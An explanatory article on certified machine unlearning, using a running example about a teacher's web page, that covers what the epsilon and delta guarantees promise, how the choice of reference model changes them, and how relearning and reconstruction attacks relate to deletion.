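# What "indistinguishable from retraining" promises in certified machine unlearning

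## What does it mean to delete data from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model that has already been trained. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program works through a collection of examples, the dataset, and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit the examples. Large language models are trained this way, and so are much smaller programs such as spam filters. Sometimes a person whose data is in the dataset wants it removed. By then, training has already adjusted the parameters to fit that person's data along with everyone else's.

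Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee that is easy to misinterpret. After the deletion, the model is the same as one trained without the deleted data, or it lies within a stated distance of such a model.

Suppose a company trains a language model on a huge collection of web pages, 20 of which state that the bridge in the town of Ostley opened in 1932. A retired teacher wrote one of those 20 pages, recording her memories of the town under her own name, and she asks the company to delete it. The company can erase the file from its dataset in a minute, but that doesn't change the model already trained on it.

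### Why erasing the file leaves the model as it was

A database record can be deleted by finding its row and removing it, but training doesn't store examples in a model as separate rows. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly locate one training example among the parameters and delete it.

The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, goes in small steps. At each step the program draws a small batch of examples, say 32, and measures how badly the model currently does on them; this measure is the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction in which the loss would grow, and moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. In words, the update rule that Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*,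 write down is:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (average gradient over the batch, computed at the old parameters)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small constant.

Suppose the teacher's page turns up in the batch at step 1,000. It accounts for one thirty-second of the average at that step, and if the company had kept a log, it could subtract exactly that contribution from the finished parameters. But this would not undo the page's effect on later steps. Each gradient is computed at the current parameters, and step 1,001 starts from where step 1,000 ended. Its gradient therefore differs slightly from what it would have been without her page, and so does the gradient at every later step. Thudi and colleagues discuss a method called amnesiac machine learning, which keeps such a log and subtracts the logged contributions. They object that the deleted examples still had a part in decisions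 that led to the final model.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, knew of no efficient way to calculate a page's whole knock-on effect on a complex model and reverse it. Unless somebody had saved a copy of the parameters before the page was first used in training, they saw no better option than retraining from scratch. Measuring one example's effect on a model was still an open problem for Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure requests against machine learning models. They also note that models can memorise some training data and reproduce them word for word, while other examples may leave hardly a trace, because the model has limited capacity or because of chance in the order of training. Neither the teacher nor the company can tell from the dataset which of these happened to her page.

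### How a data protection right became a research problem

The legal pressure comes mostly from Europe. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), entitles people to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". The grounds include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. Exceptions include freedom of expression and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. The right covers the teacher's page because it contains her name and memories. The page also gives the year a bridge opened, but the right doesn't cover that fact because it concerns no living person.

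The idea is older than the regulation. Cao and Yang (2015) gave the field its name in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, after a "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court had led Google to remove 171,183 links. They observed that taking down a link does not remove the data that a system has derived from the original, which they called its lineage. For example, one of their lab members lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search record. Cao and Yang also wanted unlearning for security, because an attacker can slip false examples into a malware detector's training data, and its operators then need to remove them quickly.

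Cao and Yang rebuilt the learning procedure so that it depends on the data only through a small number of sums. A very crude model of Ostley, for example, could be just a tally of how many pages give each year for the bridge. Deleting the teacher's page lowers one count from 20 to 19, and the result is identical to a fresh tally of the remaining pages. With Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this method cut the time for a deletion from more than a day of retraining to less than a second. It works well for simple statistical models but poorly for neural networks, because each step of training a neural network makes a new calculation from the data that depends on the results of all the earlier steps. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the approach drifts away from true retraining unless the number of steps is small.

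*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) responds to an email that one of the team received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data, but thousands of models had been trained on the collection. The paper defines a deletion as successful if its result has the same probability distribution as retraining on the remaining data. Most later work uses some form of this definition. The paper also notes that every learning procedure already supports perfect deletion, since anyone can retrain from scratch, so the difficulty is doing it with less computation. Deletion does not guarantee privacy. A model that simply prints its entire dataset can delete a record perfectly by printing the dataset without it, but it still reveals every remaining record.

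They reduced the computation needed for one simple task, sorting data points into clusters, where their methods were on average over 100 times faster than the standard procedure across six datasets. Deleting data from large neural networks was much harder, and still is.

Lawyers have not settled how far Article 17 applies to a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that authorities must decide case by case whether a given model counts as anonymous. If it does not, the GDPR applies to it. Grasshoff and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a person can then insist on full retraining. Some legal scholars hold that Article 17 supports the demand, because only full retraining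 has a proven guarantee. The French authority, CNIL, considers retraining so expensive that a company may in principle refuse.

The question matters because the right to erasure is among the data rights that people use most, according to the EDPB (2026), which had 32 authorities look into it during 2025. In July 2026 the board opened a consultation on draft guidance about collecting training data from the web, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft from privacyworld.blog, again contrasts search engines, which can verifiably drop a result for one person on request, with models, whose operators can only filter the output. This slightly overstates the limit, because retraining does remove one person's data, but filtering is usually all that a company with a very large model will be willing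 to do.

### The model that retraining would have produced

Four terms are enough to state the goal precisely. The *training algorithm* is the procedure, including its random choices, that turns a dataset into a model. The *forget set* is the part of the training data to be deleted, which in Ostley is one page. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data, here the company's other web pages, including the 19 others that mention the bridge. The *reference model* is the model the training algorithm would have produced from the retain set alone. It usually remains hypothetical, because unlearning is meant to avoid the computation needed to build it.

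Unlearning informally aims to leave a model in the state it would have reached if the data to be deleted, called the forget set, had never existed. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers, uses nearly the same "as if" wording and then, as the field generally does, translates it into a statement about probabilities. Why use probabilities at all, instead of training one model without the forget set as a test and checking whether its parameters match those of the unlearned model?

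Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because training usually starts from random parameter values and draws its batches in random order. When many processors share the work, small differences in timing add more randomness. Different parameters therefore don't show that the data differed, and there is no single reference model to match. The training algorithm instead defines a distribution over possible models, some more likely than others.

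Comparing an unlearned model with only one of the possible retrained models can mislead. Suppose the pages about Ostley are vague about what the bridge is made of, and that of 100 models retrained on the retain set, 60 call it stone and 40 call it brick. If a deletion method's models always say stone, each could pass for a retrained model on its own. Cao and Yang recognized that random training complicates matters, but they would have accepted this method because they asked only that the result be consistent with one of the possible retrained systems. It fails Ginart and colleagues' definition because always saying stone is a different distribution from a 60–40 split. The difference can matter. If the teacher's page was the one that said stone, the skew is a remnant of that page, and someone who knew the method could detect it by looking at many of its models.

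Judging by the final parameters can also make a deletion seem complete when the model hasn't changed. Thudi and colleagues showed that training can reach the same parameters, to within rounding error, from two datasets that share no examples. In Ostley, suppose another site had a word-for-word copy of the teacher's page. A training run that used the copy wherever the original run used her page would finish with exactly the same parameters. The company could then truthfully say that training without her page might have produced its unaltered model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a deletion from the final parameters alone, and that the definition has to concern the procedure. A definition based on distributions does this, because a distribution describes everything a procedure might produce and how often.

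### Four ways to answer the teacher

The company could retrain from scratch on the retain set. This *full retraining* meets the definition trivially, since the result is by construction a reference model. Researchers often call it the "gold standard", although Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because of what a retrained model can still produce. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, estimate that retraining a modern model can take up to several weeks and cost up to millions of dollars. A company could collect requests and retrain for many people at once, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly.

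*Exact unlearning* reaches the same distribution as retraining with less work, but the company has to prepare for it before training begins. In the best-known scheme, from Bourtoule and colleagues, the company splits the data into portions and trains one model on each, so the teacher's request affects only the model trained on her page.

*Certified unlearning* starts from the existing model and changes its parameters, usually adding a measured amount of random noise. The result has a slightly different distribution from the reference model, but the company gets a proof that the difference stays within limits set by two stated numbers, ε and δ, in an inequality that compares the probabilities of what each procedure might produce. The proofs depend on assumptions about the model, and in 2024 nearly all of them covered models that sort inputs into fixed categories. Bogen and colleagues warned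 that they do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

Other methods come with no proof. An engineer might train the model further so that it stops repeating the teacher's page, or filter its outputs, and then test whether the page still comes up. Much of this is *suppression*, which makes an output less likely without showing that the page's influence on the model is gone. Mercuri and colleagues consider test results a useful addition to a proof but insufficient alone where privacy is at stake. Zhang and colleagues give a reason for this caution. They took image classifiers that had gone through several quick unlearning methods and tried to recover the removed knowledge by making small changes to the parameters. For every method except continued training on retained data, the results differed markedly from those of a retrained model. Many papers use "approximate unlearning"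 for both certified and unproved methods, so readers need some care with the term.

Suppose the teacher gets the best of these, and the company throws the old model away and trains a new one from the first step on every page except hers. Her page has no influence on the new model, so no test could find any. A visitor to Ostley then asks the new model when the bridge opened. Here, the model "knows" the year if it reliably gives the right one. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), the definition requires removing only the additional knowledge that the model had because of training on the forget set, which in this case was one page out of 20. The new model may therefore still know the year, although someone who hears that the data are gone will probably expect that it doesn't.

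## What do ε and δ say about the model?

A model retrained from scratch may still give the date the Ostley bridge opened. Certified unlearning produces a model close to the retrained one, and ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) measure how close. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) introduced this definition under the name "certified removal".

### Two inequalities

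Write U for the model that a deletion method produces and R for the reference model. Chance plays a part in producing both, so each has some probability of landing in any given group of models. Let T be such a group, for example all the possible models that give 1932 as the opening year. A deletion method meets the definition if, for every dataset, every example that someone might want deleted, and every group T:

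P(U is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in T) + δ

P(R is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(U is in T) + δ

P means probability, and e is the constant, about 2.718. When both lines hold, U and R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. The factor e^ε limits how much likelier an outcome can be under one procedure than under the other. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so, ignoring δ, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 148 at ε = 5.

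The definition needs both lines. In the earlier example, the deletion method's models always call the bridge stone, while 60 in 100 retrained models call it stone and 40 call it brick. If T is the group of models that call it stone, the first line is 1 ≤ e^ε × 0.6 + δ, which holds with δ = 0 when ε is at least about 0.51. If T is the group that calls it brick, the second line is 0.4 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which holds only when δ is at least 0.4, however large ε is.

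Guo and colleagues describe δ as an upper limit on the probability that the ratio limit fails. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) notes that this reading is strictly true only for well-behaved distributions. Suppose a company retrains for each request, except that each time there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it returns the old model unchanged. Its method satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. Out of a million requests, it would ignore ten on average. A sensible δ is therefore much smaller than one divided by the number of requests.

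Requiring the parameters to end up close to those of a retrained model isn't enough, as a counterexample from Guo and colleagues shows. It carries over to Ostley. Suppose a very simple model has one parameter for each page, and a parameter stays at exactly zero unless its page was in the training data. A deletion method shrinks the parameter for the teacher's page from 1 to 0.001. The result is very close to the reference model, but anyone who looks at that parameter can tell that her page was in the training data. In the inequalities, T is the set of models where the parameter isn't zero, which has probability 1 under deletion and 0 under retraining. This is why certified methods usually add random noise to hide the small difference that remains.

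If ε and δ are both zero, then e^ε is 1 and the two lines together give P(U is in T) = P(R is in T) for every T. The two distributions are therefore identical, which is exact unlearning. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) write in *The Unseen Threat* that an unlearned and a retrained model then agree on every input. That is too strong for two separate training runs, because only the frequencies of the answers over many runs have to match.

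### A promise borrowed from privacy research

The inequalities come from differential privacy. A procedure is differentially private if its output distribution hardly changes when any one person's record is added or removed. The standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013), describes this as a data holder's promise to a person that taking part in a study will not affect them, whatever other information is available.

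Dwork and Roth's main example is a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads it and raises a smoker's premiums. The study has cost him money, and strangers now know more about his health. But it would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so in their view it has not leaked his information. An older approach compares what people know about someone before and after a data release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this comparison treats everything anyone learns as a privacy violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy instead compares a world with the person's record to one without it.

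Certified unlearning applies this comparison to a model that went through a deletion and one that never saw the deleted example, whereas differential privacy concerns one training algorithm run on two datasets.

Guo and colleagues show that if the training algorithm is differentially private, the company can answer the teacher's request by doing nothing, because the model it already has is within the limits. This promise weakens as the number of deleted records grows. An algorithm can also allow certified removal without being differentially private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its examples and labels a new case by the most similar ones, so deleting an example from its store is an exact deletion. Most models trained with differential privacy lose a good deal of accuracy, even at large ε. Guo and colleagues present certified removal as a middle ground that takes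 less computation than retraining and reduces accuracy less than differential privacy.

### Could an observer tell the difference?

Balle and colleagues explain the limits set by ε and δ through a guessing game. When the game is applied to unlearning, an observer receives one model and must say whether it came from the deletion method or from retraining. A false positive is calling a retrained model unlearned, and a false negative is calling an unlearned model retrained.

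Let S be the group of models that the observer would call unlearned, let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. With S in place of T, the first inequality becomes

1 − b ≤ e^ε × a + δ

and the second inequality, applied to all the models outside S, becomes

1 − a ≤ e^ε × b + δ

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

a + b ≥ 2(1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε)

So the observer can make one kind of error rare only by making the other common. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that, in differential privacy, the two limits on errors are equivalent to the original definition. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) derived the bound on the sum of the two error rates for unlearned and retrained models in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*.

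Random guessing gives error rates that add up to 1, and the observer's advantage over chance is how far the sum falls below 1. When δ is tiny, the advantage is at most about 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 5. If the observer judged 100 models, half of them unlearned and half retrained, it would get at most 52 or 53 right on average at ε = 0.1, and 73 at ε = 1. At ε = 5 it could get 99 right, so a certificate with that ε hardly limits the observer.

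These are upper limits for an ideal observer, and real observers often do far worse. Tu and colleagues trained image classifiers with differential privacy at ε values of 50, 150 and 600. They marked a tenth of the training images for deletion, left the models unchanged, and ran standard membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given example was in the training data. The formula gives no useful limit at these ε values, yet the attacks reached an advantage of at most about 0.07 in telling the marked images from images that no model had seen. Even for a model trained without differential privacy, with nothing deleted, the advantage was only 0.41. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to weak attacks, so a failed attack is poor evidence that ε is small.

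The sum of the error rates also weights both kinds of error equally, but an observer may care much more about one, for instance because a false accusation against a company is expensive. At ε = 1, an observer who wrongly accuses only 1% of the retrained models can catch at most 2.7% of the unlearned ones. Statisticians plot such limits as a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible false-negative rate for each false-positive rate.

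Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, argue that the curve for (ε, δ) has the wrong shape for methods that add noise. They propose Gaussian certifiability, which requires an unlearned and a retrained model to be at least as hard to tell apart as two bell curves whose centres lie a stated number of standard deviations apart. They also call that number ε, but an ε of 1 allows an advantage of 0.38 under their definition and 0.46 under the older one. For a class of fairly simple statistical models with about as many parameters as examples, they proved that one correction step plus noise is enough, whereas an earlier analysis using the older kind of certificate had needed at least two steps.

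A company that deletes pages every month releases a series of models, and an observer can study them together. In differential privacy, the ε values add up in the worst case, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 may protect no better than one release at ε = 1. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore applies the bell-curve standard to the full sequence of released models rather than to each model separately.

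### What happens to the opening year?

The inequalities hold for every group of models, including the group that answers the visitor's question correctly. Suppose the 19 remaining pages are enough for the reference model to answer 1932 with probability 0.9, and the company certifies its deletion at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. The reference model is then wrong with probability 0.1, so by the first inequality the certified model is wrong with probability at most 1.105 × 0.1 + 0.00001, or about 0.111. It is therefore right with probability at least about 0.889.

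Only the teacher recorded the name of the first dog to cross the bridge. The reference model was not trained on that name and produces it with probability 0.01. At ε = 1, the certified model can produce it with probability at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 0.027. At ε = 5, the same calculation gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit. The second inequality still limits the probability, but only to 0.993.

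The table gives the limits for both facts at δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Observer's greatest advantage | Chance of the right year (reference model: 0.9) | Chance of the dog's name (reference model: 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.889 to 0.910 | 0.009 to 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.728 to 0.963 | 0.004 to 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.006 to 0.999 | below 0.001 to 0.993 |

The probabilities cover every source of chance, from the order of the training batches to the model's random choice of words when it answers. They describe the whole procedure and don't determine what one particular model will do.

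With a small ε, the guarantee is that the certified model contains about as much information as the reference model. If the reference model can name the year, a deletion method that left the certified model unable to name it would violate a strict certificate, just as a method that left it reciting the dog's name would. A smaller ε leaves less room for the model to lose information from the other pages. Someone who wants the year gone from the model may therefore be worse served by ε = 0.1 than by ε = 5, although ε = 5 would allow the model to lose the year without ensuring that it does.

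A large ε can still limit some leaks, such as the model reciting the teacher's whole page word for word. A reference model that never read the page might produce those exact 500 words with a probability so small that multiplying it by 148 makes no difference. The certified model's chance of reciting them is then at most about δ, or one in 100,000, even at ε = 5. But a model can guess short facts, and a factor of 148 can raise a small chance of guessing correctly to near certainty.

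The company can still put a filter on the certified model that blocks questions about the bridge. The filtered model no longer resembles the unfiltered reference model, but it matches a reference model with the same filter, within the same ε and δ, so the teacher's protection is intact. Only the filter hides the year, and the certificate is not evidence of how well it does so.

### Prompting, probing and fine-tuning

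The filter is an example of post-processing, which is anything someone does to a model after its release without further access to the original model. A user may prompt the released model with thousands of differently worded questions. A researcher may probe it, usually by training a small classifier on its internal values to see what they encode, or fine-tune it by continuing its training on new examples. None of this can widen the gap between a certified model and the reference model beyond ε and δ.

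For the proof, let T be the set of starting models that would give 1932 after being fine-tuned in a fixed way. The inequalities hold for every set of models, so they hold for T. If the fine-tuning involves random choices, the same argument works for each possible series of choices, and averaging over them preserves the inequalities. Kairouz and colleagues prove the general result for differential privacy, and Hsu and colleagues state it for indistinguishable models.

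The argument holds whatever the person knows, because the definition covers every example and every group of models. The person may even have the teacher's page and design the fine-tuning around it. Seeing all the parameters doesn't help either. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) stresses that certified removal is a property against observers who can read the parameters, although papers usually evaluate it with membership inference attacks that only query the model. It also proposes a stricter test for the harder case of an observer who kept the original model too.

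A certified model can still learn from fine-tuning. If someone trains it on the teacher's page, it will soon be able to give the dog's name, and so will the reference model after the same training. The guarantee limits any advantage the certified model has over the reference model to what ε and δ allow.

Suppression offers no such promise, and experiments have repeatedly shown the difference. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five common unlearning methods without certificates on a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.2. After unlearning, the models answered none of the questions in the forget set correctly. Fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of the forget set then restored a substantial part of the knowledge, as measured on forget-set questions left out of the fine-tuning data. If the questions are related, a retrained model might also improve a little after such training, so the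 right comparison is with a retrained model fine-tuned on the same data. But *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also accidentally undo unlearning. Related questions can't easily explain that result, since a model that had never learned the material would have nothing for unrelated training to uncover. The paper also reports that deliberate attacks on leading methods have recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge.

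Hsu and colleagues argue that guarantees of indistinguishability do not naturally extend to slightly altered inputs. They changed images from the forget set too little for a person to notice. On one standard image collection, more than 7% of the forget set still showed what they call residual knowledge, meaning that unlearned models recognised the altered versions more often than retrained models did. But creating an altered image from a model is post-processing, as they acknowledge, so the limits set by ε and δ still apply on average over possible models. Their theoretical point is that the ratio of probabilities may exceed its limit for particular models. By their formula, 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), the probability of this is about 3 in 100,000 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. A valid certificate with small ε and δ therefore leaves little room for the effect, and the 7% is better evidence against methods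 that have no certificate or a very loose one.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) offers a partial remedy for uncertified methods. In its tests, neither its new method, K-FADE, nor the earlier methods were robust to fine-tuning. K-FADE held up best when the new training text was general encyclopedia material but failed when the text was related to the removed topic. The remedy is to reapply the same update to the parameters after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. This works only while the developer controls the parameters, for instance when customers send in their data and the company does the fine-tuning, because people who download the model can't be made to reapply the update.

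## Which retrained model is the reference, and who is comparing?

Every limit so far compares the result of a deletion with a reference model R, which Guo and colleagues define as the model that the original training algorithm would produce from the retain set. Later papers keep the two inequalities but use a different reference, so two certificates with the same ε and δ can guarantee different things.

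### Three candidates for the reference

Let ≈ stand for "is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from". The definition from Guo and colleagues is then:

delete(train(all data)) ≈ train(retain set)

Approximate deletion can meet this guarantee only if training is random. If training always produced the same model from a given dataset, a deletion method would have to produce exactly that model, because any other result would be easy to tell apart. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the training loss. The noise makes the model somewhat less accurate for the company's users from the first day, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

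Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, avoid this cost by changing the reference:

delete(train(all data)) ≈ delete nothing(train(retain set))

"Delete nothing" means running the same deletion step with an empty request, which removes no data but still adds noise. So both sides of the comparison have noise, and the original model needs none.

The noisy reference can be noticeably worse than a freshly retrained model. Suppose a fresh model gives 1932 as the Ostley bridge's opening year with probability 0.9, and the noise lowers this to 0.6. At ε = 0.1, the unlearned model must then give the right year with probability between about 0.56 and 0.64. A deletion method that left the probability at 0.9, the same as retraining without noise, would violate the certificate.

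Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, loosen the reference further:

delete(train(all data)) ≈ some procedure(retain set)

The procedure must be the same for every dataset and forget set, and it never receives the forget set. It has to exist, but nobody has to run it. Using the original training algorithm as the procedure gives the first definition, and using training followed by an empty deletion gives the second. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use the second definition. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) also requires only that some reference algorithm exist.

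Suppose a deletion step discards the trained model and always returns the same file, in which every parameter is zero. This step satisfies the third definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, although the model is useless, because "some procedure" can be "return that file", which makes the two sides identical. It also satisfies the second definition, because an empty request returns the same file. It fails the first definition, because ordinary training would practically never produce that file. If T contains only this file, the first inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which is false for any δ below 1.

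The constant model meets the deletion requirement perfectly because the file contains nothing from the teacher's page, so usefulness has to be a separate requirement. Sekhari and colleagues define *deletion capacity* as the largest number of examples that a method can delete while its expected error on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. For a class of fairly simple models with n training examples and d parameters, they prove that a method designed for deletion can remove about n/d^(1/4) examples, compared with about n/d^(1/2) for methods that rely on differential privacy alone. With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, that is roughly 100,000 deletions compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

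The third definition also allows a stricter reference. "Some procedure" could discard every page that mentions the bridge and train on the rest. A company that matched this reference would have a valid certificate and a model that never learned the year, but under the first definition the missing year would count as a violation. A reader who knows only ε and δ can't tell which reference the company matched.

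Some evaluations compare a number calculated from each model, such as a score on the forget set, instead of the whole model. Hsu and colleagues describe a more practical form of certification that limits how far the distributions of that number may differ. The guarantee covers only what the number reveals, so two models can get the same score on a quiz about Ostley and still differ on every question outside it.

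### Where does training begin?

All three definitions refer to a training algorithm, and the company decides what that includes. Developers usually pretrain a base language model on an enormous collection of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller one. If the company counts only fine-tuning as training, the reference model starts from the same base model. Suppose the teacher's page is in both collections. The company can remove it from the smaller one, repeat the fine-tuning and truthfully report exact unlearning with ε = 0, even though the base model can still reproduce the page.

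One experiment by Guo and colleagues has this structure. They used a network that others had trained on a billion Instagram images to turn photographs into lists of features, then trained a simple classifier on those features to recognise types of scene. Their certificate covers only the classifier. They treat the Instagram images as public data that nobody needs to remove, so the certificate would not help a photographer who wanted her picture removed from that set.

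*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* requires differential privacy for a feature network trained on data that people may withdraw, and adds the network's ε and δ to those of the classifier. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the combination was 71.2% accurate at a total ε of about 0.1, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. Most of the total ε came from the feature network, so leaving it out of the certificate would have made the guarantee look about ten times stronger than it was.

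The reference can also inherit the starting point in a less obvious way. To make the test harder, Sarmasarkar and colleagues test certificates against an observer who knows the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data, and they let the reference depend on both. The certified methods they examine keep their guarantees under this test. But if the initial parameters come from a base model trained on the teacher's page, the reference starts from them too, and the comparison can't detect anything the base model learned from her.

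*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) uses the whole training run on the retain set as its reference. The method saves a copy of the model some steps before the end of training and, when a deletion request arrives, continues training from that copy on the retain set. The copy has already learned from the forget set, so the proof has to account for what it learned. A company that defined training as only the last steps could avoid this and claim an exact guarantee with almost no work.

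Hyperparameters can also carry information about deleted data. Engineers usually try several values for settings such as the learning rate or the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and keep the best. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) tuned the regularisation on the full dataset, deleted a record and retrained with the same setting, which they consider the realistic case. Their retraining is exact if the setting is a fixed part of the algorithm. If choosing the setting is part of training, the reference model would have to be tuned again without the record, and might end up with a different setting. The leak is usually tiny, since one choice among ten options can carry at most about 3.3 bits of information about the forget set. Few companies would repeat the search to delete one page, but a certificate that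 ignores the search should say so.

Text written by the old model can carry much more. Suppose that last year the company had its model write a thousand quiz questions about small towns and added them to the training data. One question asks for the name of the first dog to cross the Ostley bridge and includes the answer, which only the teacher had recorded. Her page is now in the forget set, but the quiz question is in the retain set. Full retraining teaches the new model the dog's name, and the certificate still holds perfectly, because all the definitions above take the retain set as given. To prevent this, the company would have to trace which later data came from the page and add them to the forget set.

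Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, address the case of a company that no longer has its training data. Their method uses a substitute dataset with similar statistics to calculate the correction, and adds more noise the further the substitute is from the original. The reference is still a model trained on the real retain set. Their proof assumes that the company knows the exact distance between the two distributions. The company would normally have to estimate that distance, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may then be weaker.

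### An observer with both models

In the previous section's guessing game, the observer sees one model. Someone who downloaded the company's model last year and downloads the new one today has two, and the difference between them is the effect of the deletion. If the old model can output the dog's name and the new one can't, the observer learns both the name and that somebody wanted it removed.

According to Bertran and colleagues, Chen and colleagues first outlined this risk in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021). Chen's team trained imitation models to learn how a deletion changes a model, and used them to infer whether a given record had been deleted. The attack works better on more complex models. Bertran and colleagues reconstructed the deleted record itself, from models so simple that people generally considered them safe.

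Their clearest case is linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a person's income, by multiplying each feature of a record by a parameter and adding the results. Let x be the deleted record's list of features and y its true income. Let C be a table, computed from the training data, of how the features vary together. The parameters that fit the data best satisfy one equation before the deletion and another after it, and subtracting one from the other gives:

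C × (old parameters − new parameters) = (y − the new model's prediction for x) × x

The left side is therefore the deleted record multiplied by a single unknown number, the new model's error on that record. Such models normally include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, so the attacker can remove the number by dividing the left side by its entry for that feature. If the left side is (0.5, 20, 1.5) and the first entry belongs to the constant, dividing by 0.5 gives (1, 40, 3), which might be a person aged 40 with three children. The attacker doesn't have the training data needed to compute C, but can estimate C from other people drawn from the same population.

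To test this, Bertran and colleagues split each dataset into a private half for training and a public half for the attacker. They deleted private records one at a time, fully retrained the model each time, and measured how closely the attacker's reconstruction matched the deleted record. For comparison, they used the average public record and the public record on which the original and retrained models disagreed most.

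The reconstructions were almost perfect on income data from the 2018 American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas, even though the models explained only 28% to 35% of the variation in income. The team also trained 64 imitation models to run a strong membership inference attack on a single income model, but the attack did little better than guessing.

For other kinds of model the equation holds only approximately. The team attacked image classifiers with about 40,000 parameters, which were 96.4% accurate on handwritten digits, 88.4% on pictures of clothing and 50.4% on small colour photographs. On all three datasets, the attack came closer to the deleted images than either baseline. On one type of income classifier, it only roughly matched the better baseline.

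The attacker needs the parameters of both models, and the experiments delete one record at a time. If a company deletes a hundred records together, the equation gives a weighted sum of them, from which individual records are much harder to recover. Handling requests in batches therefore offers some protection and saves computation, though the law limits how long the company can wait.

Smaller leaks require even less access. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) considers a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the most similar example. Deletion from this classifier is exact, but an attacker who can only query it before and after the deletion can recover the deleted example completely, because the answers change only for inputs that were closest to that example.

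The stricter test from Brimhall and colleagues, whose observer also has the original model, doesn't solve this, because the observer is still only trying to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Full retraining passes that test by construction, but it is what Bertran and colleagues attacked. They recommend adding differential privacy. In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) exclude such attacks from their analysis on the ground that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. That may be legally correct, but it would be little help to the teacher.

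### Requests that respond to the model

The definition from Ginart and colleagues assumes that people choose what to delete independently of the released model. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out that people often ask for deletion because of something the model revealed about them, and they call such requests adaptive. For example, researchers might show that a model leaks data about one group, and members of that group would then request deletion.

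Adaptive requests can break a guarantee that is exact for requests fixed in advance. Gupta and colleagues give an example using sharded training, a scheme from Bourtoule and colleagues. The company divides the data at random, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by majority vote. It keeps the same division after a deletion. In the example there are three parts, the dataset contains exactly two copies of every data point, and each model classifies correctly only the data points in its own part. The vote is correct when the two copies land in different parts, because two of the three models are then correct, and this happens for about two thirds of the data points.

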